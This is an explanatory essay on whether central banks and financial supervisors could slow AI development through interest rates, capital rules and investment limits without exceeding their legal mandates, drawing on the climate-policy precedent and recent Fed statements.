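# Whether using financial regulation to slow AI exceeds regulators' mandates

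## How financial regulators can affect AI development, and what the objection says

Governments use financial regulation to control lending, borrowing and the sale of investments. Central banks, bank supervisors and securities regulators hold most of the regulatory powers, and their decisions affect how much it costs a company to raise money. Building the most capable AI systems now takes very large sums, so some people see financial regulation as a way to slow AI development. Some of them fear the technology itself, while others object to the debt, electricity and land it requires.

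The main objection to using financial regulation to slow AI is that it exceeds regulators' mandates, meaning the goals the law assigns them and the powers it gives them to pursue those goals. Lawmakers have not told the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) or its European counterparts to make AI safe. Critics argue that officials who used financial powers for that purpose would be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians, an overreach usually called mandate creep. The main reply is that heavy borrowing to build AI may threaten the financial system, which regulators have a duty to protect.

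### Why AI development depends on outside money

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, needs data centers full of specialized chips. Companies have to pay for the buildings, chips and power connections well before customers pay for the output. Hyperscalers pay for much of this. They are companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that own many large data centers and rent computing to others. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from them, and also raise money by selling shares.

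Hyperscalers used to fund construction mostly from profits. Their capital spending is now close to 100% of operating cash flow, and higher at some companies, which leaves them dependent on the bond market, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. Morgan Stanley expects AI infrastructure to require nearly $3 trillion through 2028, with roughly half coming from outside financing (cited in Gomes, 2026, *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*). This financing takes the form of bonds, bank loans, new shares and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. The borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own one project and owe its debts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) points out that the people who allocate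 this capital influence how much infrastructure is built, where it goes and who controls it.

The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders demand. Companies compare it with the return they expect from a project when deciding whether to build. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and its chips will earn $2.4 billion a year for five years, after which they are worthless. That is a return of about 6.4% a year, so the project is profitable if the company's cost of capital is 5%. At 8%, it loses money, and the company cancels it or builds something smaller. But if the company expects the chips to earn $4 billion a year, the return is about 29%, and no likely change in interest rates would stop construction.

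In October 2025, Jerome Powell, as chair of the Fed, thought the AI boom looked more like the second case. He said data center spending is not "especially interest-sensitive", since companies were acting on long-run assessments and had real earnings (Fortune, 2025). The argument from earnings has weakened since then, because the spending now uses up nearly all the companies' cash, but the argument from expected returns may still hold.

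The Fed raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, and *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree*, from the trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), traced the effect on data center owners. An owner whose leases come up for renewal before its debt does can pass the higher cost on as rent, while an owner whose debt comes due first has to absorb it. Digital Realty, a large data center landlord, assumed new debt would cost it as much as 5.5%, yet it re-signed large leases at rents 66.7% higher. Tenants who accept such increases are not yet short of money. Higher borrowing costs affect a developer that rents its computing indirectly and after a delay, through its rent or through investors who want a larger share of the company for the same sum.

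### The instruments and who holds them

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets, and other borrowing costs partly follow it. The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee, the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each set one. Central banks can't use it to target AI alone, since raising it makes borrowing more expensive for a bakery as well as a data center. They also have less control over long-term rates, which matter more for a building project. Roytburg reported that in September 2026 Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, named the hyperscalers' own borrowing as one reason the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%.

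Capital requirements make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which takes losses before depositors do. The requirement applies to a percentage of each loan's value, called the risk weight. With a requirement of 8% and a risk weight of 100%, a $100 million loan needs $8 million of capital. If the supervisor raises the weight to 150%, the loan needs $12 million. If shareholders expect a 12% return and the bank's other funding costs 5%, using an additional $4 million of capital costs the bank $280,000 more a year, or 0.28 percentage points on the loan. The effect is small, but a supervisor can apply it to one class of loan, which a central bank cannot do with the policy rate.

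Three agencies write US capital rules: the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. In the European Union, legislators set most of the rules, and the ECB can add requirements for the large banks it supervises. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, sets the rules alongside the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. US policy has recently moved toward looser rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*, from his confirmation in April 2026, that one change in November 2025 cut required capital by more than $200 billion.

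The same supervisors issue guidance to banks on what kinds of lending they consider prudent. Guidance does not bind a bank the way a rule does, but the supervisors who issue it also conduct the next examination of any bank that ignores it.

Central banks set collateral rules for their loans to banks. A bank borrowing from the central bank must pledge assets, and the central bank decides which assets it will accept and at what discount, or "haircut". With a 20% haircut, a bank could borrow $80 million against $100 million of data center bonds. If the central bank refused those bonds, banks would find them less useful to own and would want a higher return for holding them.

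Disclosure rules govern what companies must tell investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes them in the United States, and the Financial Conduct Authority writes most of them in Britain. In the EU, legislators set the main requirements and national authorities enforce them. Disclosure raises a company's cost of capital only if investors dislike what they learn.

Investment bans stop certain investors from holding certain assets. None of the central banks has a general power to ban investment in a technology. In the United States, such limits come from Congress or the states, and different agencies administer them. The Treasury restricts some investment in Chinese technology, the Labor Department enforces the duties of private pension managers, and state regulators limit what insurers may own.

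### The goals that the law assigns

The table gives the key words of each body's goals. It includes the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators led by the Treasury secretary. Congress created FSOC after the 2008 crisis to look for dangers that no single agency would see. It can place a financial company under Fed supervision, but it mostly investigates and recommends.

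| Body | Operative words | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in monetary policy | "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates" | Federal Reserve Act |
| OCC | "safety and soundness" of banks; "fair access to financial services" | National Bank Act |
| FDIC | to "insure" deposits; to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices | Federal Deposit Insurance Act |
| FSOC | "identify risks to the financial stability of the United States"; "respond to emerging threats" | Dodd-Frank Act |
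| SEC | "protection of investors"; "efficiency, competition, and capital formation" | Securities Exchange Act |
| ECB | "maintain price stability"; as supervisor, "safety and soundness of credit institutions" | EU Treaty; 2013 regulation on bank supervision |
| Bank of England | "maintain price stability"; "protect and enhance the stability of the financial system" | Bank of England Act 1998 |

None of the wording in these mandates concerns the safety of a technology, and some of it weighs against slowing one. "Capital formation" means helping companies to raise money, and "fair access" is hard to reconcile with refusing loans to a lawful industry. The ECB and the Bank of England also have secondary objectives to support wider economic policy as far as price stability allows. The most promising basis for regulators to act on AI is "financial stability". It is not among the Fed's monetary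 goals, but the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Fed to set stricter standards for the largest banks to limit risks to stability. Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks stability belongs at the center of the Fed's mandate and should at times come first. He also thinks the Fed should find out who holds the AI industry's debts before raising interest rates.

Warsh reads the Fed's goals narrowly. At his first press conference as chair, he described its "legislative remit" as price stability and maximum employment (Gargano 2026, *In His First Meeting as Federal Reserve Chairman*). Fed officials habitually leave out the third goal, moderate long-term rates. AI affects the Fed's decisions through prices and jobs. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, has said that the AI building boom is adding to demand for electricity and some goods and is beginning to affect prices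 (Axios 2026, *Warsh*). Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, has argued that an expected productivity boom calls for more vigilance about inflation than a surprise one (Axios 2026, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*). Both arguments point toward higher interest rates. Rugaber (2026) reported in November, in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, that Warsh listed two dangers, widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if the investment disappoints.

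The Fed's employment goal could work against using the policy rate to slow AI. Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment, so it would probably cut rates if companies replaced large numbers of workers with AI, as Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025) explains. The more AI disrupted employment, the cheaper it might become to borrow money to build more of it.

### The objection, and the four questions inside it

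Lawmakers give financial regulators unusual freedom. Central bankers set interest rates without instructions from elected politicians, and bank examiners do much of their work in confidence. People tolerate this because the tasks are narrow and the public can judge the results, at least roughly, against a stated goal. Deciding how fast to develop AI is different because it involves national security, jobs, science and possibly catastrophe, and voters disagree about all of them. An official who made credit more expensive for AI companies out of fear of their products would be settling that disagreement with a power granted for another purpose. The official would probably also have to call it a financial measure, since the statute doesn't cover the real reason. A successor could use the same method against oil companies or gun makers, or to give AI companies cheap credit.

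Warsh appears to accept the conclusion. Roytburg reported that when asked in September 2026 about the alarm over AI safety, Warsh said such decisions are for "other parts of the government". On fiscal policy, he has said that independence means "we stay in our lane". Gomes, who wants a more active Fed, still writes that central bankers "have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding". The principle applies to loosening rules as well as tightening them. Sheila Bair, a former chair of the FDIC, invoked it against a plan to relax capital rules to help the market for government debt, in a 2025 column reposted by the speakers' bureau WWSG as *Proposed weakening of capital rules for big lenders*. She argued that a regulator's job is to keep the financial system safe and stable, whatever the government needs to borrow.

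The objection runs four questions together, and a policy can pass on one and fail on another.

Whether a regulator has the legal power to issue a rule depends heavily on its reasons. Suppose bank supervisors found that data center loans default more often than the current risk weight implies. They could raise the weight, and slower AI development would be a side effect. If they issued the same rule because they thought AI was dangerous, none of the goals in the table would support it.

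Democratic legitimacy is about who ought to decide, which a good legal argument does not settle. An AI catastrophe would surely disrupt banks, so a clever lawyer might fit AI safety under "financial stability", and a court might agree. Citizens could still object that nobody had voted for the policy. That objection would lose most of its force if Congress ordered the same measure by statute.

Financial regulation is also poorly suited to singling out dangerous AI development. A lender can examine a data center's tenant, lease and debts, but it can't easily tell whether the chips inside are being used to train a dangerous model or answer customer-service email. A higher cost of capital also affects careful and careless developers alike, and it has the least effect on those with the most cash.

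Finally, trying to slow AI could hurt the regulator itself. The Fed is already under strain. Warren's written questions to Warsh refer to a Justice Department criminal investigation of Powell and quote President Trump's talk of firing him. The Fed has drawn criticism even for studying AI. FedScoop (2026) reported that Warsh had to defend his task force on productivity and jobs after questions about its members' financial stakes in AI. The three members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Microsoft executive and a professor who also does research for Anthropic. Inaction can hurt regulators too, as it did those who missed the mortgage risks before 2008.

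### Who has proposed what

The most explicit plan to stop the AI buildout that includes financial measures comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), by Kate Brennan and Alli Finn, has the stated aim of "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data center development in the United States. Its reasons for this are the strain on water and other resources, pollution, energy bills and lost tax revenue, and do not include AI safety in the sense of keeping powerful systems under control.

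Most of the toolkit deals with zoning, water and electricity. The financial proposals appear near the end, in a federal section on the danger of an economic collapse. Brennan and Finn want Washington to repeal tax breaks for data centers, to investigate "circular" deals in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another, and to stop public companies from using special-purpose vehicles to keep data center debt off their balance sheets. They praise four senators, including Warren, who pressed FSOC's chair in January 2026 to investigate the debt behind the buildout. The strongest measure, which also appears separately as AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, would keep pension funds and other big investors away from speculative securities tied to data centers. One option is mandated divestment, which would require pension funds to sell securities whose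 collateral depends on data centers. The others are stricter duties for fund managers and fuller reporting of exposure.

AI Now's only justification for the divestment rule is that savers could lose money in a downturn. It addresses the proposal to "federal policymakers", which could include Congress, and the mandate objection would largely not apply to a law that Congress passed. A regulator that imposed the rule alone would be in a weaker position, because it would have to prove the danger to pensioners, and opponents would quote the toolkit's subtitle, which refers to interventions "to Stop Rampant AI Data Center Expansion", as evidence of the real motive. The dozens of groups that endorsed the toolkit's local and state proposals did not formally review the federal ones. AI Now also openly calls for a federal moratorium on new data centers, so its program does not depend on financial regulation.

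Few proposals name AI safety as their purpose, and it is hard to find a clear official or academic call for an existing financial regulator to slow AI for safety reasons. Officials have framed their warnings in terms of financial stability. Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB said in November 2026 that rapid advances in AI pose several risks to financial stability (Central Banking, *AI may be going too far, too fast*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026). A month later he called for an AI "kill switch" (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). That call goes further than most central bankers have gone, but it is not a proposal to raise AI companies' borrowing costs.

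Writers who start from safety tend to borrow the methods of financial regulation without giving financial regulators the job of applying them to AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) models oversight of AI laboratories on the buffers and early warnings that financial supervisors built after 2008. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* recommends an industry-funded body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which could require safety measures before a model's release. Others look to insurers and investors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers could set and adjust safety requirements for developers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) calculates that if investors used 1% of the world's managed assets to reward responsible AI, about $330 billion would move. That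 proposal works through the supply of capital, but investors would direct it rather than regulators.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors pacing frontier development. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* sets out direct requirements for how companies allocate their computing power. Under such limits, a company could shift computing power from developing new models to serving customers or safety research. By contrast, a lender that charges more to finance a whole data center makes all three uses more expensive.

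## Why independent regulators are held to narrow goals, and how the climate dispute tested this

From about 1990, governments in many countries gave their central banks independence on the understanding that they would keep to a narrow job. The legal scholar Lastra, in *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence*, calls this the narrow model. Under it, a government makes the central bank responsible for keeping prices stable and stops giving it orders about interest rates. The objection to slowing AI through financial regulation draws on the reasons for this arrangement. The best evidence of what happens when central banks stretch their mandates comes from their work on climate change.

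### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise. Workers and employers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper relative to what it produces, so companies hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. The government gets the extra jobs before the election, but the inflation continues after those jobs are gone. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, described the general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The best policy to announce is no longer the best policy to carry out once people have relied on the announcement.

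A simplified version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983 shows why good intentions don't solve this. Let π be inflation in percent and πᵉ the inflation that the public expected. The government scores its results as

4(π − πᵉ) − π²/2

where 4(π − πᵉ) is the benefit of surprise inflation and π²/2 is the harm that inflation does. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. Keeping the promise scores 0, while inflation of 4% scores 16 − 8 = 8, so the government breaks it. But the public can work this out, and expects 4% from the start. Inflation of 4% now surprises nobody and scores −8. Delivering zero would be worse still, at −16, because wages would be too high and companies would lay people off. The country ends up with 4% inflation and no additional jobs.

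Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who worries about inflation more than the public does. If the banker gives surprise inflation a weight of 2 instead of 4, inflation settles at 2%, and the government's own score for the outcome improves from −8 to −2. Rogoff did not recommend a banker who cared only about inflation, because that banker would bring inflation to zero but do nothing about a recession.

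This works only if politicians can't overrule the banker, and they do try. The economist Burton Abrams found in Richard Nixon's Oval Office recordings that Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for looser policy in February 1972, nine months before an election. The NZ Initiative, a New Zealand think tank, recounts this in a column on central bank independence, but concedes that economists have had trouble finding a regular election cycle in the statistics. Like Lastra, it compares politicians who give up control of interest rates to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. It adds that Odysseus would never have agreed to be tied up if he had expected the crew to sail somewhere else.

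The economic argument for independence covers little beyond interest rates. Lastra points out that it was developed with monetary policy in mind, and that anyone who extends independence to bank supervision has to reassess the foundations. Supervisors need protection from the banks they oversee as well as from politicians, and in a banking crisis they have to work closely with the government. This matters for AI because the tools that can single out one kind of borrower are supervisory, and the case for protecting supervision from politicians is weaker than it is for monetary policy.

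### What a democracy may delegate, and whether AI safety qualifies

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out a test for delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). The book deals with officials whom neither ministers nor legislators can direct from day to day. Tucker would give a task to such officials only under these conditions:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor whether the agency meets it.
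- The public's preferences are fairly stable and concern a serious harm.
- Politicians could not credibly commit to the policy themselves.
- The tools can confidently be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can check its reasoning.
- The agency does not have to make big choices about distribution, values or political power.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency.
- Society respects the agency's leaders enough that they care about their reputation for delivering.

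Control of inflation meets most of these conditions reasonably well. For AI safety, the strongest argument for independence is that a government may struggle to keep its commitments. Suppose a government announced that it would stop the training of any model that failed a safety test. Once a leading company had spent $50 billion on such a model, or a rival country had trained one, the government would have strong reasons to waive the test. The announcement would be more believable if the decision belonged to an official whom the government could not overrule. Losing control of a powerful AI system would also be a serious harm by anyone's definition. But independence protects a settled policy from later temptation, and neither Congress nor the EU's legislators have settled how fast AI should advance. Public preferences about inflation are much more stable, since hardly anyone wants more of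 it.

The lack of a measurable goal is a bigger problem. The Fed aims for 2% inflation on a published price index, and anyone can see when it misses. A year without an AI catastrophe could mean that a regulator had done its job, that there was no danger, or that everyone was lucky. Officials could count data center loans or computing power, but those figures measure how much AI there is, not how dangerous it is. A supervisor could meet a lending target while the least careful developer kept training models with its own cash.

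Financial stability is hard to measure too, and legislators have delegated it anyway. Tucker argues that they should decide how severe a shock the financial system has to withstand, which gives the agency a standard to meet. The NZ Initiative makes a similar point about bank capital. It concedes that the idea of systemic risk is always a bit fuzzy, but says a central bank that wants higher capital requirements has to run stress tests, and outsiders can dispute the results. An AI safety regulator would need an equivalent, such as a list of dangerous abilities and a test for each, and central banks have no expertise in writing one. Since a higher risk weight barely changes the cost of a loan, few people could be confident that it would make AI safer.

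Slowing AI would also involve the kind of choice that Tucker wants to leave to elected politicians, because it could affect jobs, science and national security. If regulators slowed AI by making borrowing more expensive, they would favor companies that already have cash and give them more power over the technology.

Someone who favors wider use of financial powers could reply that central banks already make large distributive choices. Under quantitative easing, they create money and buy bonds to lower long-term interest rates. The Bank of England's purchases reached £895 billion, and the program at its height equaled about 40% of the country's annual output, according to Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*. The policy works partly by raising the price of financial assets, which benefits their owners. This counts against the claim that central banking is purely technical.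 But the Bank made those purchases to meet its inflation goal, and would have had to defend them if they had not served it. A bank that restricted credit to make AI safer could not justify doing so by that goal. Many people who object to a wider role for central banks also object to quantitative easing. Warsh says he disagreed with a second round of it in 2010, when he was a Fed governor, and he resigned soon afterward.

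Tucker's conditions therefore weigh against making an independent central bank responsible for AI safety. They weigh much less against regulation by a ministry or the legislature, since voters can remove the people in charge. Because the conditions concern legitimacy, a court deciding whether a regulator had legal power to act would not apply them.

### Green monetary policy and market neutrality

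In December 2017 eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System, and more than a hundred others later joined. In public debate, people often confused two parts of their work. One was checking whether floods, storms or a sudden move away from fossil fuels could bankrupt lenders and insurers. The other, called green monetary policy, was using a central bank's own lending and bond purchases to help cut emissions.

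The sharpest argument about green monetary policy was over market neutrality, the principle that a central bank's purchases should not favor one company over another. When the ECB began buying corporate bonds in 2016, it followed this principle by buying them roughly in proportion to what was on the market. Heavy industry and utilities issue a lot of bonds. Sini Matikainen, Emanuele Campiglio and Dimitri Zenghelis calculated in 2017 that 62% of the purchases were in manufacturing and electricity and gas production. Those sectors accounted for well over half of the euro area's greenhouse gas emissions but only 18% of its economic output.

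Jens Weidmann, president of Germany's Bundesbank until 2021, defended neutrality. He argued that a central bank that penalized some industries and promoted others would be correcting a market failure, and that this is a task for elected politicians, who can use carbon prices and taxes. But he proposed that the euro area's central banks consider buying bonds only from companies that met climate reporting requirements, because a central bank needs to know the risks of what it owns.

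Isabel Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, argued in a 2021 speech, *From market neutrality to market efficiency*, that market prices leave out most of the damage from emissions. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to the market therefore repeats that error and may reinforce it. The ECB partly adopted this view, and from October 2022 it tilted its corporate bond purchases toward companies with better climate performance. Nine months later, because inflation was high, it stopped replacing maturing bonds under its main purchase program, which left almost no purchases to tilt. A central bank that uses bond purchases for another purpose, whether to address climate change or to slow AI, has to stop when monetary policy requires it, even if the other problem remains.

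Van 't Klooster and Monnet (2024), in *Mandates are Never Narrow*, go further than Schnabel. They find at best a shallow legal basis for market neutrality, and they dispute that any central bank has a narrow mandate. "Price stability" leaves open which prices, over what period and by what means. Energy prices cause much of the short-term movement in inflation, so a central bank could reasonably decide that stable prices require a faster move away from fossil fuels. Higher interest rates bring inflation down now but discourage investment in wind and solar power, which could raise inflation later. They propose a lower rate on central bank loans that refinance green projects. Many European central banks did something similar for exports until the late 1990s. Officials who decline to offer such a rate are also using their discretion, because the mandate leaves that choice to them.

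They also doubt that lawmakers can fix the problem by rewriting the mandate. Congress gave the Fed a full employment goal in the late 1970s, but within a few years the Fed under Paul Volcker had raised interest rates enough to push unemployment to about 11%. The ECB has had a secondary duty to support the EU's general economic policies since its founding, yet its officials mentioned this duty in only 11 speeches between 1998 and 2019.

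This is a strong argument against the idea that central bankers can simply read the law and obey it, but a much weaker reason to trust them with more responsibilities. If officials can read almost any policy into their mandate, the public needs some other check on them, and van ‘t Klooster and Monnet agree. They criticize the ECB for having "effectively assigned itself a climate mandate" in 2021 without properly consulting the EU's political bodies. They want the European Parliament and member state governments to propose how the ECB should rank its secondary objectives. They also want a European Credit Council, an advisory body that would gather outside views and help Parliament question the bank. Both they and the critics worry about unaccountable officials, but the critics want central banks to do less, while van ‘t Klooster and Monnet want elected politicians to help decide what central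 banks do.

Critics also warned about consequences. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, said in 2021 that central banks were putting their independence at risk by taking up political causes such as climate change. The economist John Cochrane suspected that the talk of financial risk was a pretext. According to the NZ Initiative, he told an ECB conference that a central bank might also prepare for worse pandemics, a war between China and Taiwan, or cyberattacks on banks. To him, the ECB seemed interested only in climate change, which offered a chance to expand its remit. He did not claim that climate policy was wrong, since a policy can be worthwhile when a legislature authorizes it and still be a very bad idea for a central bank.

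New Zealand offers some support for Cochrane's suspicion. Research by its central bank in 2018 concluded that climate change did not threaten financial stability, and according to a news report, the bank tried to keep the research from coming out. The bank later tested whether insurers could survive more frequent severe weather and found that they would stay solvent and profitable. Even so, its 2021 annual report used "climate change" more often than "inflation". Word counts prove little about how officials spend their time, so the stress test is better evidence. It shows that a central bank can check a claim about financial stability and find it unsupported.

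### The American retreat

The Fed never went as far as the ECB. In January 2023 Jerome Powell, then its chair, told a conference in Stockholm that "we are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker'". He said that without explicit legislation, it would be inappropriate for the Fed to use monetary policy or bank supervision to promote a greener economy. But he said the Fed had a narrow duty to make sure banks understood their climate risks. That year the Fed asked the six largest US banks to estimate their losses under various climate scenarios, but the results did not affect their capital requirements. It also joined the FDIC and the OCC in issuing principles on climate risk for banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

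Even this modest program did not last. The Fed left the climate network on January 17, 2025, saying the network's work had spread to matters outside the Fed's statutory mandate. In October 2025 the three agencies withdrew the principles, saying their general rules on risk management were enough. In April 2026 Virginia Business reported that the Fed had largely abandoned any focus on climate change.

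The Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System in December 2020, a month after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and left three days before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2025, Fed Chair Jerome Powell told Congress that he would not call climate change a current threat to financial stability, though it might become one. Congress did not change the Fed's mandate during this period. The Fed may have had good reasons for each decision, but an institution that appears to change its reading of the law with each election loses some of the benefit of being independent.

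Warsh (2025) emphasized this timing in *Commanding Heights*, an April 2025 lecture. He argued that central bankers should stay away from bandwagons and that the Fed had become "a general-purpose agency of government". He said it has neither the expertise nor the authority to make political judgments on climate change and social inclusion. His complaint about inclusion refers to 2020, when the Fed redefined maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal". The new wording was a political gesture unless it changed something, in which case Congress should have had a say.

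Warsh also argued that the Fed should stay within its mission for its own protection. People tolerate an independent central bank because it keeps prices stable. He called price stability the Fed's "plot armor", the protection that keeps a film's hero alive. Before 2021 the public might have overlooked a lot of mission creep, but once inflation surged, grand ambitions left the Fed more exposed to attack. Warsh recommended institutional neutrality, a principle from university governance under which an institution takes no position on political questions unless they plainly threaten its core mission.

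Warsh says that the Fed's drift into other fields coincided with its failure on inflation and led to policy errors, but he doesn't show that climate work caused any of them. Inflation also rose steeply in countries whose central banks had taken quite different positions on climate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* suggests that the critique may be somewhat overstated, since the Fed mostly looked at how banks priced climate risk in their loans. Bank regulators do the same for cybersecurity.

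There is also little sign that climate work endangered the Fed's independence. It did cause political trouble in March 2022, when Sarah Bloom Raskin, Biden's nominee for the Fed's top supervisory post, withdrew after Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, opposed her over her views on climate and energy. But Trump's threats against Powell were mostly about interest rates, which Trump wanted lowered and which are central to the Fed's mandate. Staying within that mandate did not protect the Fed from his threats.

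### What Warsh has said as chair

At his confirmation hearing in April 2026, Warsh repeated that the Fed must keep to its own responsibilities and should not serve as "an appellate court" for matters that others decide. He also said in *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh* (Warsh, 2026) that the Fed's independence is strongest in setting interest rates. He said its officials do not deserve the same deference in bank regulation and supervision, where he promised to work with the administration and Congress.

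Warsh's view implies that a president who wanted banks to lend less, or more, to AI developers would have a stronger claim on the Fed's cooperation than one who wanted a different interest rate. The Fed would still need a legal basis for discouraging or encouraging that lending, and how far a president can direct the US financial agencies is a separate legal question.

As Fed chairman, Warsh has been willing to look at almost anything that affects the economy. He told reporters in June that the central bank needs "a wide lens but a narrower remit", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). His example was the conflict in the Middle East, which affects the Fed's work but isn't its responsibility. He treats AI the same way. In August Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, called it a new variable with consequences for monetary policy and attributed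 more than half of the year's growth in business investment to the AI buildout. He also said that corporate borrowers were paying unusually little above government rates, that banks' standards for business loans were on the easy side, and that he would be "hard pressed" to describe financial conditions in general as restrictive. Warsh offered these facts as part of a judgment about demand and inflation, though a central banker who wanted to slow AI could have used them to argue for tighter credit.

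By November, Fed staff had begun to model how AI might affect the economy. *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) lists three scenarios. In the first, productivity rises and workers share the gains. In the second, growth is strong but workers lose jobs. In the third, investors are disappointed, and the economy then recovers without the hoped-for gains in productivity. The last two correspond to dangers Warsh has named. He called the scenarios illustrations, not forecasts. He also said that AI gives power to bad actors and that the Fed was thinking especially about weak points in critical infrastructure.

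*Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) describes the Fed's role in the AI boom as undefined so far. That seems right for its role in studying AI, but Warsh has been clearer about its powers. He said in September that decisions about AI safety belong to other parts of the government. He has not suggested in his speeches as chair that the Fed should restrain AI because of what the technology might do, though the speeches leave room for higher interest rates that happen to restrain it. Rugaber reported that Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson gave one reason rates might rise. If AI makes companies permanently more productive, they will want to invest more, and their demand for funding could push up interest rates even while inflation falls.

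### How far the climate comparison carries over to AI

Climate change and AI pose a similar problem for financial regulators. In both cases a company can seriously harm people who have no dealings with it, and lenders have little reason to take that harm into account. Activists turn to the financial system because it reaches thousands of companies at once, and because "financial stability" is broad enough that they can argue it covers their cause. Schnabel's point that market neutrality is not really neutral would also apply to AI. The large technology companies now issue so many bonds that a central bank buying corporate debt in proportion to the market would help finance data centers.

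The comparison between climate and AI fails because elected governments have taken different attitudes to the two. When the ECB tilted its bond purchases toward greener companies, it could point to the Paris Agreement of 2015 and to a 2021 EU law that makes net zero emissions by 2050 a binding target. Critics said it was using the wrong tool, but they couldn't say it was working against the policy of elected politicians. American central bankers had no comparable statute to cite, and they did far less and stopped sooner. This suggests that how far a central bank can go depends more on legislation than on the seriousness of the harm.

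Governments largely support AI developers. An executive order from January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Britain adopted a plan that month to expand its computing capacity. The EU's AI Act of 2024, the most extensive of the safety rules legislators have passed, places duties on developers but doesn't limit the pace of development. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no equivalent of an emissions target. A central bank that tried to slow AI for safety reasons would therefore be opposing its government's stated policy. If it asked politicians for guidance, as van ‘t Klooster and Monnet recommend, the politicians might well tell it to help AI companies raise money.

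Climate policy also has a unit of measurement, tons of carbon dioxide. A bank can at least roughly estimate a borrower's emissions, and a central bank can adjust its asset purchases accordingly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much danger a loan to an AI company adds.

In one respect, though, regulators have a better case for acting on AI than they had on climate change. Much of the damage from warming lies decades away, beyond the life of most bank loans, which made it hard to show a present threat to the financial system. AI companies and their landlords are borrowing very large sums now, against chips that wear out or become obsolete within years. In the Fed's own scenario of disappointed investors, a downturn could begin in the stock market and involve no dangerous AI.

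The NZ Initiative, a think tank, briefly discussed technology companies in its column on the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. It argued that because everything in the economy is connected, a duty to protect financial stability could become a duty to oversee everything. New technologies bring investment booms that sometimes end in crashes, it said, but nobody expects central banks to oversee the technology sector. A central bank that claimed a mandate to regulate the flow of money into tech companies would be "drawing a bow too long to be tenable". The think tank offered this as an example of obvious overreach and did not consider a case in which debts tied to one technology could threaten lenders. But it accepts that a central bank may impose higher capital requirements when stress tests show that banks could otherwise fail. If stress tests showed this risk from data center loans, a supervisor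 could raise capital requirements within the limits the column describes.

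## AI overinvestment as a threat to financial stability

Regulators do not need an AI safety mandate to act if loans to AI companies endanger the financial system. Nobody knows whether customers will pay enough for AI to cover what the companies have borrowed. If they don't, the losses could reach insurers, pension funds and banks, and then people who have nothing to do with AI. Elizabeth Warren and three other senators made this argument in January 2026, and by the end of November the Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England had all published warnings about AI debt.

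### How losses could spread

The senators' letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) begins its account of the danger with the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn. It cites estimates that the companies spent $400 billion on construction in 2025 and might take in $60 billion of revenue. The comparison is a little unfair because a data center earns money for several years. But repaying $400 billion over five years at 8% interest would take about $100 billion a year of income after running costs, and each new year of construction adds to that amount. The companies also can't wait long for the revenue, because they say their chips last up to six years and many analysts suspect the real figure is lower.

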